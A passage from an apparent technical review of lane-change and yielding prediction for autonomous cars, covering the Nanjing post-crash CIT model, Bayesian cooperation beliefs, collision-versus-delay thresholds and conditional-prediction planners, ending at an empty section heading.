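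Asamoah and colleagues removed short tracks and implausible lane reversals, but their cleaning rules do not correct positions. They also tested the model with random noise added to its inputs, including noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in distances and 0.5 m/s in speeds. This lowered the reported accuracy on I-80 from 90% to 68%. The camera errors, unlike random noise, occur at the same places in the training and test data, so a model can learn to reproduce them. An error of 0.19 m at 1 second is therefore measured against recorded positions that are themselves wrong by more than a metre at some boundaries.

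A single drone filmed each section of motorway in highD, so the results on that dataset are a useful check. Three seconds before the lane change, the scene model's F1 scores were 94.8% for keeping the lane, 91.2% for moving left and 89.5% for moving right. These scores were similar to those in California. The model's position error was 1.33 m at 4 seconds, although GRIP++ was 0.01 m more accurate at 2 seconds.

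### Attention is not influence

Attention weights show how a network combines its inputs, not which drivers influence one another or where a driver is looking. When Lu and colleagues added risk measures to *KnowLCP*, its intention predictor gave more weight to surrounding vehicles. They interpret this as a sign that awareness of risk makes human drivers more alert to their surroundings, but the weights alone don't establish that.

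In the worked example, the new follower had a weight of 0.75. If a third neighbour appears with the same score as the follower, the follower's weight falls to 0.43, although nothing has changed between the follower and the lane changer. The weights also add up to 1 even when no neighbour affects the driver. A neighbour with a high weight may make little difference to the forecast if later layers discard its contribution.

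Even if the network relies on the follower, the lane changer's driver may not be responding to it. Both drivers may be braking for the same queue ahead, so one car's motion could help to predict the other's without causing it. To measure influence, researchers have to change one driver's situation and observe the other, as the Delft group did by varying the cars' starting positions and speeds. Planning a merge requires distinguishing influence from correlation, because a follower that is braking for a queue may not brake for the merging car.

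## When followers refuse to yield: lane changes after crashes in Nanjing

The models tested on the Californian recordings don't forecast yielding separately, but Chen and colleagues made it a prediction target in their 2026 study of lane changes after crashes. When a crash blocks a lane, the drivers behind it have to move over, often from near standstill, and drivers in the next lane often don't let them in.

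No autonomous car took part. The model forecasts the lane changer's path, so it suits an autonomous car that is observing the scene. An autonomous car stuck behind the crash would have to change lanes itself and would mainly need the forecast of whether the follower will yield.

### A year of filming and 50 crashes

Crashes are rare and unpredictable, so the group filmed a merging section in Nanjing with a high crash rate. A drone hovered 300 m above about 400 m of road during the morning peak on working days from October 2021 to October 2022. More than 200 hours of usable video included 50 crashes, about one every four hours. The group extracted 1,374 lane changes by vehicles that came up behind a crash in their lane, excluding vehicles that squeezed past without leaving the lane.

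In one of these cases, the lane changer starts to move sideways when there is a gap in the target lane. The new follower closes the gap and overtakes. A second gap opens behind that car, but the next driver also closes it and overtakes. The third driver holds back, and the lane changer merges in front.

Each time a car overtakes, it becomes the new leader and the car behind it becomes the new follower, so a forecast of yielding may concern several drivers in succession. According to Chen and colleagues, most existing predictors assume that a lane change proceeds without such interruptions.

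### Comparison with ordinary lane changes

The group compared these manoeuvres with equal numbers of mandatory and discretionary lane changes at the same site. The mandatory ones came from the merging lane.

| | After a crash | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rejected gap | 79.4% | 28.6% | 21.7% |
| Average duration | 18.5 s | 12.4 s | 10.9 s |
| Average starting speed | 1.3 m/s | 4.7 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
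| Share of time without yielding (only lane changes with a rejected gap) | almost 50% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| TTC below 2 s at some point | 41% | 16% | 9% |
| TTC below 1 s at some point | 16% | 6% | 4% |

The first row gives the share of lane changes that met a refusal, but planning a merge requires the share of individual followers who refuse. We can calculate a minimum for that share because every completed lane change ends with one follower who yields. If 79.4 out of 100 lane changes each involved a single refusal, 79.4 followers would have refused for every 100 who yielded, or 44% of all followers. The true share is higher because some lane changers met several refusals. The same calculation gives at least 22% for mandatory and 18% for discretionary lane changes.

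Followers may refuse to yield because of the speed difference rather than the crash itself. Vehicles behind a crash start their lane changes at lower speeds, while traffic in the target lane is less affected and passes them at a greater speed difference. The group did not compare lane changes that began at similar speeds. Followers might therefore refuse to yield just as often to an autonomous car pulling out of an ordinary queue.

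The difference in TTC should also be adjusted for duration, because each lane change is classified by its lowest TTC and a longer manoeuvre has more time to reach a low value. A TTC below 2 seconds was 2.6 times as common in lane changes after a crash as in mandatory lane changes, but about 1.7 times as common per second of manoeuvre. A TTC below 2 seconds is also less alarming at low speed. A follower closing at 2.5 m/s with a TTC of 2 seconds is 5 m away, and braking at 1.5 m/s² would match the lane changer's speed after closing only 2.1 m of that gap.

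### When a rejected gap counts as a refusal

Chen and colleagues define non-yielding as a follower accelerating or advancing so that the gap closes and the lane changer can't merge. But they label the model's training data according to which gap the lane changer finally used. They label everything before that gap appears as non-yielding and everything afterwards as yielding. If the lane changer uses the first gap, the whole manoeuvre counts as yielding.

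This rule treats every unused gap as the follower's doing. The label is the same whether the lane changer hesitates and misses a usable gap or the follower speeds up to close it. In one example, the lane changer was moving at 0.65 m/s and the new follower at 3.18 m/s. According to the study, this difference in speed prevented the lane changer from using the gap. Yet the follower could have matched the lane changer's speed by braking gently over about 2 m of closing distance. The label doesn't show whether the follower refused to yield or the lane changer never made a serious attempt.

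The rule can also miss refusals to yield. In *Evaluating the safety and efficiency impacts of forced lane change*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) examined lane changes in which the two vehicles at some point overlapped side by side, with the lane changer's rear bumper behind the new follower's front bumper. These made up 28% to 36% of lane changes at three merging sites in Nanjing and Chongqing. In their illustrated example, the follower first tries to close the gap, then brakes to avoid a sideswipe and lets the other vehicle in. Because the lane changer uses the first gap, this follower would count as yielding from start to finish under the later study's labelling rule.

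Different definitions of yielding also give very different rates. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which classified followers by their motion, only 231 of 4,698 (5%) overtook the lane changer before it moved in. A planner's designers need to know which behaviour counts as yielding before they can use "the probability of yielding".

Researchers often label yielding in hindsight because recordings contain positions but not intentions. Lee, Marchetti-Bowick and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Interaction and Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving using Graph Neural Networks*, compared the future paths of two vehicles. If the paths crossed, they labelled the vehicle that arrived first "going" and the other "yielding". If the paths did not cross, they labelled each vehicle as "ignoring" the other. Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction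 Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, object that this misses road users who never get to move, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb while cars go by. They instead speed up the slower road user's recorded path to a normal speed and check whether the paths would then have crossed.

The Nanjing labels have a similar limitation. All 1,374 lane changes eventually succeeded, so a follower yielded in each one. The model has no examples of drivers who gave up or were still waiting when the recording ended.

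### From one second of motion to a set of paths

The model, CIT, is named after its three parts: a conditional variational autoencoder, an interaction module and a Transformer. Its input is one second of motion, in ten frames, for five vehicles: the lane changer, the crashed vehicle, the new leader, the new follower and the vehicle behind the new follower. Each frame gives each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and steering angle. In the example with three gaps, the vehicle whose driver finally yielded would not be among these five at the start.

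The interaction module forecasts yielding. It treats the vehicles as nodes in a graph, whose edges contain their relative speeds, relative accelerations and distances, and combines this information by graph attention, as the Californian scene model does. It then averages the results over all the vehicles, joins the ten frames together and calculates a number x for each future time step. A sigmoid function turns this number into a probability:

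P(yielding) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

An x of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an x of 2 gives 88%. A 5-second forecast contains 50 of these probabilities, one for every tenth of a second.

The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) represents what the past motion leaves open. Two drivers with the same recent motion may do different things, and a model that gives one answer can't show that. A CVAE describes the remaining uncertainty with a short list of numbers z, called latent variables. From the past motion, the network calculates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of them, then draws

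z = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Suppose there were only one latent variable, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If ε is −1, z is −0.3, and if ε is 1, z is 0.7. After training, the first value might lead to a path that stays behind the crash and the second to one that moves over quickly. Drawing z repeatedly produces a set of possible paths.

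A small network then combines the past motion, the latent variables and the yielding probabilities. The Transformer decoder turns the result into a path, with one position for each future time step. The model uses the same yielding probabilities for every path in a set, so if yielding has a probability of 50%, the output doesn't show which paths are for a follower that yields and which are for one that doesn't.

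The group trained all the parts together by minimizing a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = w₁ × path loss + w₂ × latent loss + w₃ × yielding loss.

- The path loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the true positions.
- The latent loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal. For each latent variable it is ½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. This limits how much the network can store in z and so discourages it from memorizing individual cases.
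- The yielding loss is the cross-entropy between the forecast probabilities and the hindsight labels. If the model gives yielding a probability of 80%, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the label is "yielding" and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it is not.

### A yielding forecast without a score

Chen and colleagues report how accurately the model forecasts the lane changer's path, but not how accurately it forecasts yielding, which matters more for a merging autonomous car. In the 79.4% of lane changes with a rejected gap, followers did not yield for almost half the time. Averaged over all lane changes, that is about 40% of the time. A program that always predicted yielding would therefore be right about 60% of the time, which suggests a minimum standard for the model's yielding forecasts.

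The 2023 model's 94% accuracy is not a substitute for the missing figure, because that study covered faster traffic, defined the follower's response differently and excluded every follower who overtook the lane changer.

We also don't know whether the yielding probabilities are calibrated.

### What the yielding module contributes

The group removed the interaction module and retrained the rest of the model. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres, and the ADE of convolutional social pooling, the strongest of five competing methods.

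| Forecast period | Without the interaction module | Full CIT model | Convolutional social pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 2 s | 0.116 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| 3 s | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 4 s | 0.512 | 0.442 | 0.503 |
| 5 s | 0.842 | 0.713 | 0.803 |

Over 5 seconds, the module reduced the ADE by 15%, from 0.842 to 0.713 m, and the final displacement error (FDE) by 12%, from 2.149 to 1.897 m. Without it, the model was less accurate than social pooling at every forecast period.

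This test doesn't show that the yielding labels caused the improvement, because removing the module also removes the graph, with its explicit distances and relative speeds. To test the labels separately, the group could have kept the module and set w₃ to zero, so that the network could use those 50 numbers in any way that improved its path forecast.

Lee and colleagues ran that test on their own model, using data on 68,878 vehicles recorded by autonomous cars in North America. A version that treated each vehicle separately had an average position error of 2.051 m over 5 seconds. Modelling the interactions with hindsight labels reduced this to 1.611 m, but switching off the label loss reduced it further, to 1.579 m. Even a version that received the true labels did no better, at 1.638 m. The labels did give the network's categories a meaning that people could check. In simulated encounters,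 the model trained on labels moved the vehicles as "yielding" and "going" would suggest.

Mészáros and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about labels after comparing several ways of defining interactions within one model, on four sets of recordings. Forecasts got worse more often than not when the network had to learn the connections itself, but often improved when it was given labels for which road user passes first. Whether labels helped in Nanjing remains untested.

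Part of the gain may instead come from less varied paths. Chen and colleagues score a set of 20 paths by its average error, which penalizes variety. If the true positions scatter around their mean in a bell curve, a model whose paths reproduce that scatter has an average error 41% larger than one that always forecasts the mean. In their examples, the interaction module made the paths cluster more tightly. That is an improvement if the module rules out paths that drivers would not take, but a model that understates its uncertainty would also score better.

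### Small errors at crawling speed

According to the study's abstract, the method improves on existing ones by more than 10% in both ADE and FDE across the forecast periods. The results show gains of that size over the version without the interaction module and over three of the five competing methods, but not over social pooling and Social GAN at the shorter forecast periods. Its ADE was 6% lower than that of social pooling at 1 and 2 seconds, 10% lower at 3 seconds and 11% to 12% lower after that. At 2 seconds, its FDE was 0.292 m, compared with 0.294 m for Social GAN, which learns to generate realistic paths.

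Differences of a few millimetres mean little here because the group's software locates a vehicle's centre in the video with an average error of 0.04 m, more than twice the model's ADE at 1 second. Smoothing removes some of this error, but it also makes the recorded paths easier to forecast.

The low speeds also keep the errors small. At the average starting speed of 1.33 m/s, a vehicle covers 6.7 m in 5 seconds, so an FDE of 1.9 m is more than a quarter of the distance travelled. Laughter's model for merge zones had an FDE of 10.2 m in free-flowing traffic, but a car at 20 m/s covers 100 m in the same time, so the error is about a tenth of the distance. Neither the absolute nor the relative error shows which model is better. Fast cars often hold their speed, which makes them easy to forecast over long distances, while a driver behind a crash may stop, creep forward or pull out.

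A constant-velocity forecast would show how hard the Nanjing cases are, but the group did not include one. For a vehicle accelerating steadily at a very gentle 0.17 m/s², such a forecast would match CIT's ADE of 0.713 m over 5 seconds. Vehicles waiting for a gap may accelerate less than that, while merging vehicles probably accelerate more. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) separates easy cases from hard ones by also reporting errors without the vehicles that a constant-velocity forecast places within 3 or 5 m of their true final position. The same filter would show whether CIT's advantage lies in the hard cases.

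### Forecasts of crashes that never happened

None of the lane changes in the test data ended in a crash, so any predicted collision with another vehicle's recorded path is false. The false-crash rate is the share of test cases in which this happens. CIT and the version without the interaction module each produced 20 paths per case, and a case counted if any of them collided. Social pooling produced only one path per case.

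At 5 seconds, the false-crash rate was 1.9% for CIT, 3.1% for social pooling and 5.1% without the interaction module. CIT's advantage over social pooling is greater than this gap, because a collision in any of its 20 predicted paths counted as a failure. Between 0.1% (one path in each failed case) and 1.9% (all 20) of its individual paths collided. A lower rate would reduce unnecessary braking by an observing car.

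A low false-crash rate alone does not make a forecast safe to use. A model that always predicted the lane changer would wait behind the crash would rarely forecast a collision, but it would miss every merge. The test also can't show whether CIT would predict a real crash. The group therefore compared the number of encounters in each range of TTC, and CIT came closest to the true numbers. This supports using CIT to estimate how risky a site is. It is weaker evidence that CIT can judge a single encounter, because the totals can be right even if the model assigns the danger to the wrong vehicles.

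The calculation also uses the other vehicles' recorded positions, which a car on the road would not have. Those drivers were responding to what the lane changer did. If the lane changer had pulled out a second earlier, as a forecast might suggest, the new follower might have braked and avoided the collision that the test counts.

### Transfer to two other sites

The main test may be easier than forecasting at a new crash, because the group split the lane changes at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Each crash had about 27 lane changes on average, so vehicles that passed the same crashed car in the same queue probably ended up in both sets.

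The group therefore also applied the trained model, without retraining, to 325 lane changes after crashes on another Nanjing expressway and 117 in Chongqing. These are the ADEs over 5 seconds, in metres:

| Site | CIT | Convolutional social pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.713 | 0.803 |
| Second Nanjing site | 0.761 | 0.917 |
| Chongqing | 0.784 | 0.970 |

At the two new sites, CIT's error grew by 7% and 10%, while social pooling's grew by 14% and 21%. This is the best evidence for the model, since none of these crashes appeared in the training data. It suggests that crashes shared between the training and test data did not account for most of CIT's accuracy at the original site. But all three sites are in large Chinese cities and were filmed in the morning peak, so the result is weak evidence about drivers elsewhere. The group reports only path errors for the new sites. The share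 of followers who yield, and how well the model predicts it, could differ much more between sites.

### Forecasting the follower as well

CIT forecasts a path only for the lane changer. An autonomous car waiting to merge plans its own path and needs a forecast of where the new follower will be. A yielding probability does not provide that, because a follower who yields by holding a steady speed and one who yields by stopping will be in different places 3 seconds later.

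Rowe and colleagues show how labels of this kind can support a forecast for every vehicle. Their model predicts which of two vehicles will reach the point of conflict first and calls it the influencer. It forecasts the influencer's path, then forecasts the other vehicle's path given that one. For a lane changer L that goes ahead of a follower F, the calculation is

P(both paths) = P(path of L) × P(path of F, given the path of L).

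If the follower is likely to go first, the order is reversed. On INTERACTION, a set of recordings from several countries, forecasting the vehicles in order rather than all at once reduced the FDE modestly, from 0.643 to 0.630 m, or by 2%. For interacting vehicles that were hard to predict, meaning that a constant-velocity forecast misplaced them by at least 5 m, it fell from 0.854 to 0.826 m, or by 3%. Both comparisons use the best of six forecasts.

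Chen and colleagues say that work remains on joint forecasts of the surrounding vehicles and on planning methods for autonomous cars behind a crash. To be useful for planning, a joint forecast would also have to be conditional on the autonomous car's own actions.

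## Estimating whether a driver will let the car in: hidden cooperation models

The Nanjing model gives a probability of yielding, but a merging car also needs a rule for acting on that probability. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, built a system that judges whether the driver who would end up behind the autonomous car will make room, and whether that judgement is certain enough to change lanes. They tested it in a simulation where the autonomous car is stuck behind a slower vehicle in the right-hand lane and tries to move left, where another car is coming up from behind. Wang and colleagues point out that drivers can signal a lane change but not an intention to yield or pass.

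### Positions are visible, willingness is not

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. A planner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

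In a merge, the car can measure the positions and speeds of the vehicles but not the follower's willingness to cooperate. Because this part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner therefore maintains a belief, a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and chooses actions based on it.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, represented willingness by a single number, the cooperation level c, between 0 and 1. Their simulated follower obeys the intelligent driver model (IDM), with one addition. It treats the merging car as the vehicle ahead if

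merging car's time to the merge point < c × follower's time to the merge point.

A driver with c = 1 makes room for any merging car that will reach the merge point first. A driver with c = 0.5 who is 4 seconds from the merge point makes room only for a car that will get there within 2 seconds. A driver with c = 0 ignores the merging car until it has merged. In the traffic that Bouton and colleagues simulated, cars move at about 5 m/s with some gaps of less than 2 m, so the merging car often can't get in unless another driver makes room.

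### Updating the belief

Bouton and colleagues simplified the belief to two possibilities, fully cooperative or fully uncooperative. At each step, their filter predicts what the follower would do in either case and compares the predictions with what it did. If b is the probability of cooperation before the observation, then

new b = b × P(observation | cooperative) ÷ [b × P(observation | cooperative) + (1 − b) × P(observation | uncooperative)].

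This is the Bayesian filter from the motorway tests without its transition step.

Suppose that after the car signals, a cooperative driver brakes with a probability of 0.6 and holds speed with a probability of 0.4. For an uncooperative driver, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The car starts with a belief of 0.5 that the driver is cooperative. A cooperative driver is six times as likely to brake, so braking raises the belief to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86. If the driver holds speed instead, the belief falls to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.45) = 0.31. If the driver brakes and then holds speed, the belief is 0.73. Two observations of braking give 0.97 and three give 0.995, provided each is independent evidence.

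Gentle yielding is harder to detect, and the followers who made room in Nanjing's ordinary traffic hardly braked at all. Bouton and colleagues assumed random deviations of 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed, because otherwise a single observation would have settled whether a driver was cooperative. Suppose a cooperative driver would brake at 1 m/s² and an uncooperative one would hold speed. After one step of half a second, their speeds differ by only 0.5 m/s, so a follower that brakes exactly as the cooperative driver would raises the belief that it is cooperative from 0.50 to just 0.53. After 5 seconds, a follower that started at 5 m/s has stopped, but the belief is still only about 0.79.

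The belief still reduced collisions. Over 1,000 simulated merges, a planner trained by trial and error collided in 2% of cases when it received only positions and speeds, and in about 0.6% when it also received the belief. A planner that received the true cooperation levels did no better. Another planner, which searched ahead through possible actions, was fastest when it assumed that every driver would cooperate. When it assumed that nobody would, it was slowest and most often failed to merge within 50 seconds. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that their learned planners would need a separate safety mechanism on the road. The simulated drivers also followed the same rule that the filter uses to predict them, an advantage it would not have with human drivers.

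### What each error costs

If the car misjudges whether a follower will yield, it may merge in front of one that does not, or wait when the follower would have yielded. *Dynamic Inference* (Xu, 2021), a theoretical paper, proposes a small penalty for waiting unnecessarily and a large one for wrongly predicting that the follower will yield, especially when the follower is close.

Let p be the probability of yielding, D the cost of a delay and C the cost of a collision. Suppose for now that merging in front of a follower that does not yield always causes a collision. The car should then merge only if

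(1 − p) × C < D, or p > 1 − D/C.

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 0.99. At a belief of 0.86, merging has an expected loss of about 14 delays, while waiting loses one. In the example above, the car should still wait after the follower has braked twice and merge only after the third observation.

The threshold depends on what happens after a wrong forecast. If the follower brakes late or the car turns back in nine out of ten such cases, only one in ten ends in a collision and the threshold falls to 0.90. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold rises to 0.999 even at that collision rate.

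Developers set the trade-off between collisions and delay when they design a planner's rewards. Bouton and colleagues gave 1 point for completing the merge and −1 for a collision, and reduced the value of later rewards by 5% per half-second. A certain merge 5 seconds later is therefore worth 0.60 points. If p is the probability of merging now without a collision, merging now is worth p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.60 when p is above 0.80. In this simplified choice, the planner would accept a collision risk of up to about 20% to save 5 seconds.

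In *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021), Li, Sun and colleagues penalize their planner 1,000,000 points for a collision, 100 times the 10,000-point penalty for each one-second step outside the target lane. A classifier trained on real traffic data uses the vehicles' positions and speeds to estimate whether the follower will yield. The planner then simulates possible actions over the next 10 seconds and carries out the first step of the best sequence.

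However, the planner assumes that the follower will certainly yield if the estimated probability is above 0.85 and will certainly refuse if it is lower. At an estimate of 0.86, it simulates only a follower that yields, so it doesn't apply the million-point penalty to the 14% chance of refusal. The planner's own cost function would justify a threshold of about 0.99 if every refusal led to a collision. Choosing a new action every second reduces the danger, because the car can still drop back if the follower accelerates. In one simulated example, the car drops back and merges behind both cars.

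The planner succeeded in 497 of 500 simulated trials, compared with 437 when it predicted the other cars with a standard Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). But the simulated drivers followed the same model as the better predictor, with parameters from the same learned range. In 200 scenarios from recorded traffic, 190 of the planned paths were free of collisions. The recorded drivers could not respond to the planned path, so some of the ten collisions might not have happened on the road, and the test can't show whether a driver would have yielded to the autonomous car.

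### A yielding estimate from 36 encounters

Wang and colleagues estimate yielding with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability for each dependence. Its inputs are the distance between the car and the follower, their relative speed and acceleration, and the follower's social value orientation, a term from psychology for how people weigh their own benefit against other people's. The orientation is an angle, where 0° means caring only about oneself and 45° means giving both equal weight. For each intention, yielding or passing, the network multiplies the probabilities of the four inputs by the prior probability of that intention. It then scales the two results to add up to 1, as in the belief update.

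The group calculates the angle from the cars' motion:

angle = arctan(distance the lane changer advances ÷ distance the follower advances).

Both distances are covered in the same interval, so the angle depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. A follower travelling at 42 m/s behind a car at 30 m/s has an angle of 36°, which rises to 45° if the follower slows to 30 m/s. The angle therefore adds little to the relative speed, yet the network treats the two as independent evidence. If a speed difference favours yielding by 6 to 1, counting it twice makes the odds 36 to 1 and raises the belief that the driver will yield from 0.86 to 0.97.

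The training data contain 36 conflicts from the US-101 recordings. The follower yielded in 16 and passed in 20. Each conflict provides 61 frames, from 3 seconds before the midpoint of the lane change to 3 seconds after. About half of the 2,196 frames come from after the midpoint, when the outcome is easier to see. The group labelled the conflicts according to who went first and the follower's social value orientation, so the orientation partly determines the labels it is then used to predict.

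Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the yielding estimate is, and a sample of 36 is too small to support a threshold of 0.99. Even an estimator that classified 36 new encounters correctly could have a true error rate of up to 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Fewer collisions, but still one in thirteen

The car chooses its actions with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action. The car can move left, move right, accelerate, slow down or hold its speed. The yielding probability is one of the network's inputs, so the car has no fixed threshold above which it merges.

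The group tested each method in 5,000 simulated episodes of the training scenario. The table includes three of the five comparison methods.

| Method | Collisions | Completed lane changes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, another learning method | 20.98% | 78.16% | 25.8 m/s |
| Plain DQN | 16.74% | 83.10% | 26.6 m/s |
| Dueling DQN, the best competitor | 14.84% | 84.76% | 26.9 m/s |
| DQN with yielding estimate | 7.52% | 92.02% | 26.2 m/s |

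Adding the estimate to the plain DQN more than halved the collision rate and hardly reduced speed. The car still crashed in 376 episodes, about one in thirteen. These crashes made up almost all of the 399 episodes that ended without a completed lane change, whereas a cautious planner would fail mostly by staying in its lane.

The rewards may explain this. At each step, the car can earn up to 1 point for its lane and 1 for its speed, while a collision subtracts 1 point. A collision also ends the episode, so the car loses later rewards, but the penalty itself is no larger than the lane reward for one step in the best lane, which is far from a ratio of 100 to 1.

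We also learn little from the test about recognising human intentions, because IDM and MOBIL control the surrounding cars, which have no hidden intention to yield or pass. In the group's example of yielding, the follower starts 10 m behind the autonomous car and is 12 m/s faster. Even if all 10 m were free space, it would have to brake at 7.2 m/s² to stay behind. In the example of passing, it is 10 m/s faster and would have to brake at 5 m/s². MOBIL's safety criterion, with its usual limit of about 4 m/s², would reject both lane changes. The comparison includes only other learning methods, so we don't know whether the yielding estimate prevents more collisions than a simple limit on the follower's braking would.

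### Scoring drivers by their style

Another approach infers cooperativeness from how a person drives in general. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, sorted drivers on I-80 into aggressive, normal and conservative groups, using the average, maximum and variation of their speed and acceleration. Their model calculates one cooperation score from driving style and another from the immediate situation, such as distance and relative speed, then combines them:

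cooperation = α × style score + (1 − α) × situation score.

The model learns the weight α, which rose from about 0.45 to more than 0.63 during training. Qiu and colleagues conclude that style provides a stable signal and that the situation adds a noisier correction.

However, the training data don't record whether a follower yielded. The model learns to predict whether the lane changer will change lane, and the only part of its training aimed directly at the cooperation score pulls that score towards a neutral 0.5. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance of yielding. The reported accuracy of 94.2% also refers to the lane changer's decision. The model's F1 score was 0.938 with both the style and situation scores, 0.930 with style alone and 0.925 with situation alone, compared with 0.924 for a version that imitated recorded decisions without any cooperation score. The style score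 may also partly reflect the traffic, since a driver's average speed in a queue depends on the cars ahead.

In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the autonomous car revises its estimate of the follower's driving style during the merge. Style here means the preferred time gap, about 1 second for aggressive drivers and 2 seconds for conservative ones. In one simulation, the autonomous car accelerates to merge and, half a second later, the follower accelerates to refuse. The autonomous car then classes that driver as aggressive, lets them pass and merges in front of a more conservative driver further back.

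### A lasting trait or a response to the situation?

If cooperativeness is a lasting trait, evidence from a few seconds ago is as useful as new evidence. Wang and colleagues call social value orientation a stable personality trait, and Li and colleagues assume in their planner that a driver's willingness to yield stays constant. Yet in Wang's recorded examples, the social value orientation angle rises while a yielding follower slows down and falls while a passing one speeds up, as expected of an angle calculated from a ratio of speeds.

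The Delft and Nanjing studies of human drivers provide better evidence. Most of it suggests that yielding depends more on the situation than on the driver's character, because the cars' positions and speeds predicted well who went first and who made room. Personal differences probably exist too, since the Delft model needed different risk thresholds for different people. But neither study observed the same driver encountering several lane changers, which would be needed to separate the driver's character from the circumstances.

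A planner can allow for drivers changing their minds by restoring the transition step to the belief update. Suppose a driver has a 5% chance of switching between cooperative and uncooperative from one observation to the next. A belief of 0.99 then falls to 0.94 before the next observation. With the likelihoods used earlier, the belief never rises above 0.9896, just short of the 0.99 threshold, even if the follower brakes every time. A planner that assumes a fixed trait would pass the threshold after three observations.

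*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini et al., 2023) simulates such a change. Three seconds into a merge, a normal driver turns aggressive and closes the gap. The autonomous car, which has been accelerating to merge in front, updates its belief about the driver, brakes to a stop near the end of the merging zone and lets the other car pass. In 100 random scenarios, this planner caused no safety violations (too short a TTC or time gap to the follower) once it had enough computing time. A planner that assumed every driver was normal was overconfident and unsafe, even with more computation. The better planner was too slow for a real car because, in these case studies, it simulated 150 possible futures per decision at about 0.2 seconds each, or 30 seconds in total.

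### Keeping safety separate from the estimate

If a planner can't trust its yielding estimate to 99%, it can limit the estimate to decisions where a mistake would be harmless. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) lets the car merge only if merging would be safe in a defined worst case, in which the follower accelerates at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s and the new leader brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². Otherwise, the car must remain able to stop before the merge point. A neural network uses the other cars' recent motion to choose only how the car approaches, for example by keeping its speed up in case a gap opens or by slowing down early.

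The simulations had no collisions, so the estimate affected only speed and comfort. With other traffic averaging 8 m/s and 70% of drivers cooperative, the car took 9.4 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 seconds for a planner that did not respond to cooperation. When only 10% were cooperative, the times were 13.3 and 13.8 seconds. The network needed time to recognise cooperation, and extending the motion history from 0.1 to 2.4 seconds shortened the average trip from 15.9 to 14.1 seconds.

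This protection could prevent merging in dense traffic. If a follower is 10 m from the merge point and travelling at 5 m/s, in the worst case it arrives after 1.3 seconds, and the car must clear the merge point half a second before that. The simulated cooperative drivers avoided this problem by slowing towards a stop. The cooperative followers in ordinary traffic in Nanjing widened the gap by only a few metres, which may not be enough to satisfy a worst-case rule. On a motorway, the rule would also have to allow for a higher maximum follower speed, and would therefore require longer gaps.

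## Planning on how others will react: simulated merges with conditional predictions

A car that merges only when the worst case would be safe may never get into a lane of dense traffic. In August 2026, Mustafa and colleagues tested a planner that forecasts how the new follower would react to each path the car might take. In these tests, the autonomous car changes lanes and software controls the other cars.

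### The frozen robot problem

Suppose traffic in the target lane moves at 5 m/s with gaps of 6 m. The autonomous car is 5 m long and its planner requires 2 m of free space at each end, so it needs a gap of 9 m. If the predictor forecasts that every vehicle will hold its speed, no gap reaches 9 m, so the planner rejects every path into the lane as unsafe and the car keeps waiting. A real follower might drop back 3 m once the car's nose reached the line, enough to open the gap to 9 m, but a fixed forecast leaves out any reaction to the car's movement.

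This is the frozen robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010 for robots in crowds. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019), Isele simulated an extreme version, with average gaps as small as 2.4 m between cars 4.8 m long. A car that looks for a large enough gap in such traffic may wait indefinitely.

### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

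Conditional prediction gives the planner a separate forecast for each plan. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, a group mostly from Waymo, phrase the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). They trained a neural network on recordings totaling 18 years of continuous driving. The network received the past motion of all vehicles and usually the future path of one of them, and had to forecast the others. Recordings contain no plans, so the group used the path that the vehicle actually took.

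Knowing this path reduced the average position error of the six most likely forecasts, weighted by their probability, by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 m. The error of the most accurate of the six fell by only 3%. Knowing the path therefore helped mainly by shifting probability towards the right forecast.

A planner can use such a network to compare its options. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generates 10 to 30 candidate paths and forecasts how other road users would react to each. It then scores the paths for speed, comfort and safety, using weights learned from human driving.

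### Observing a merge and forcing one

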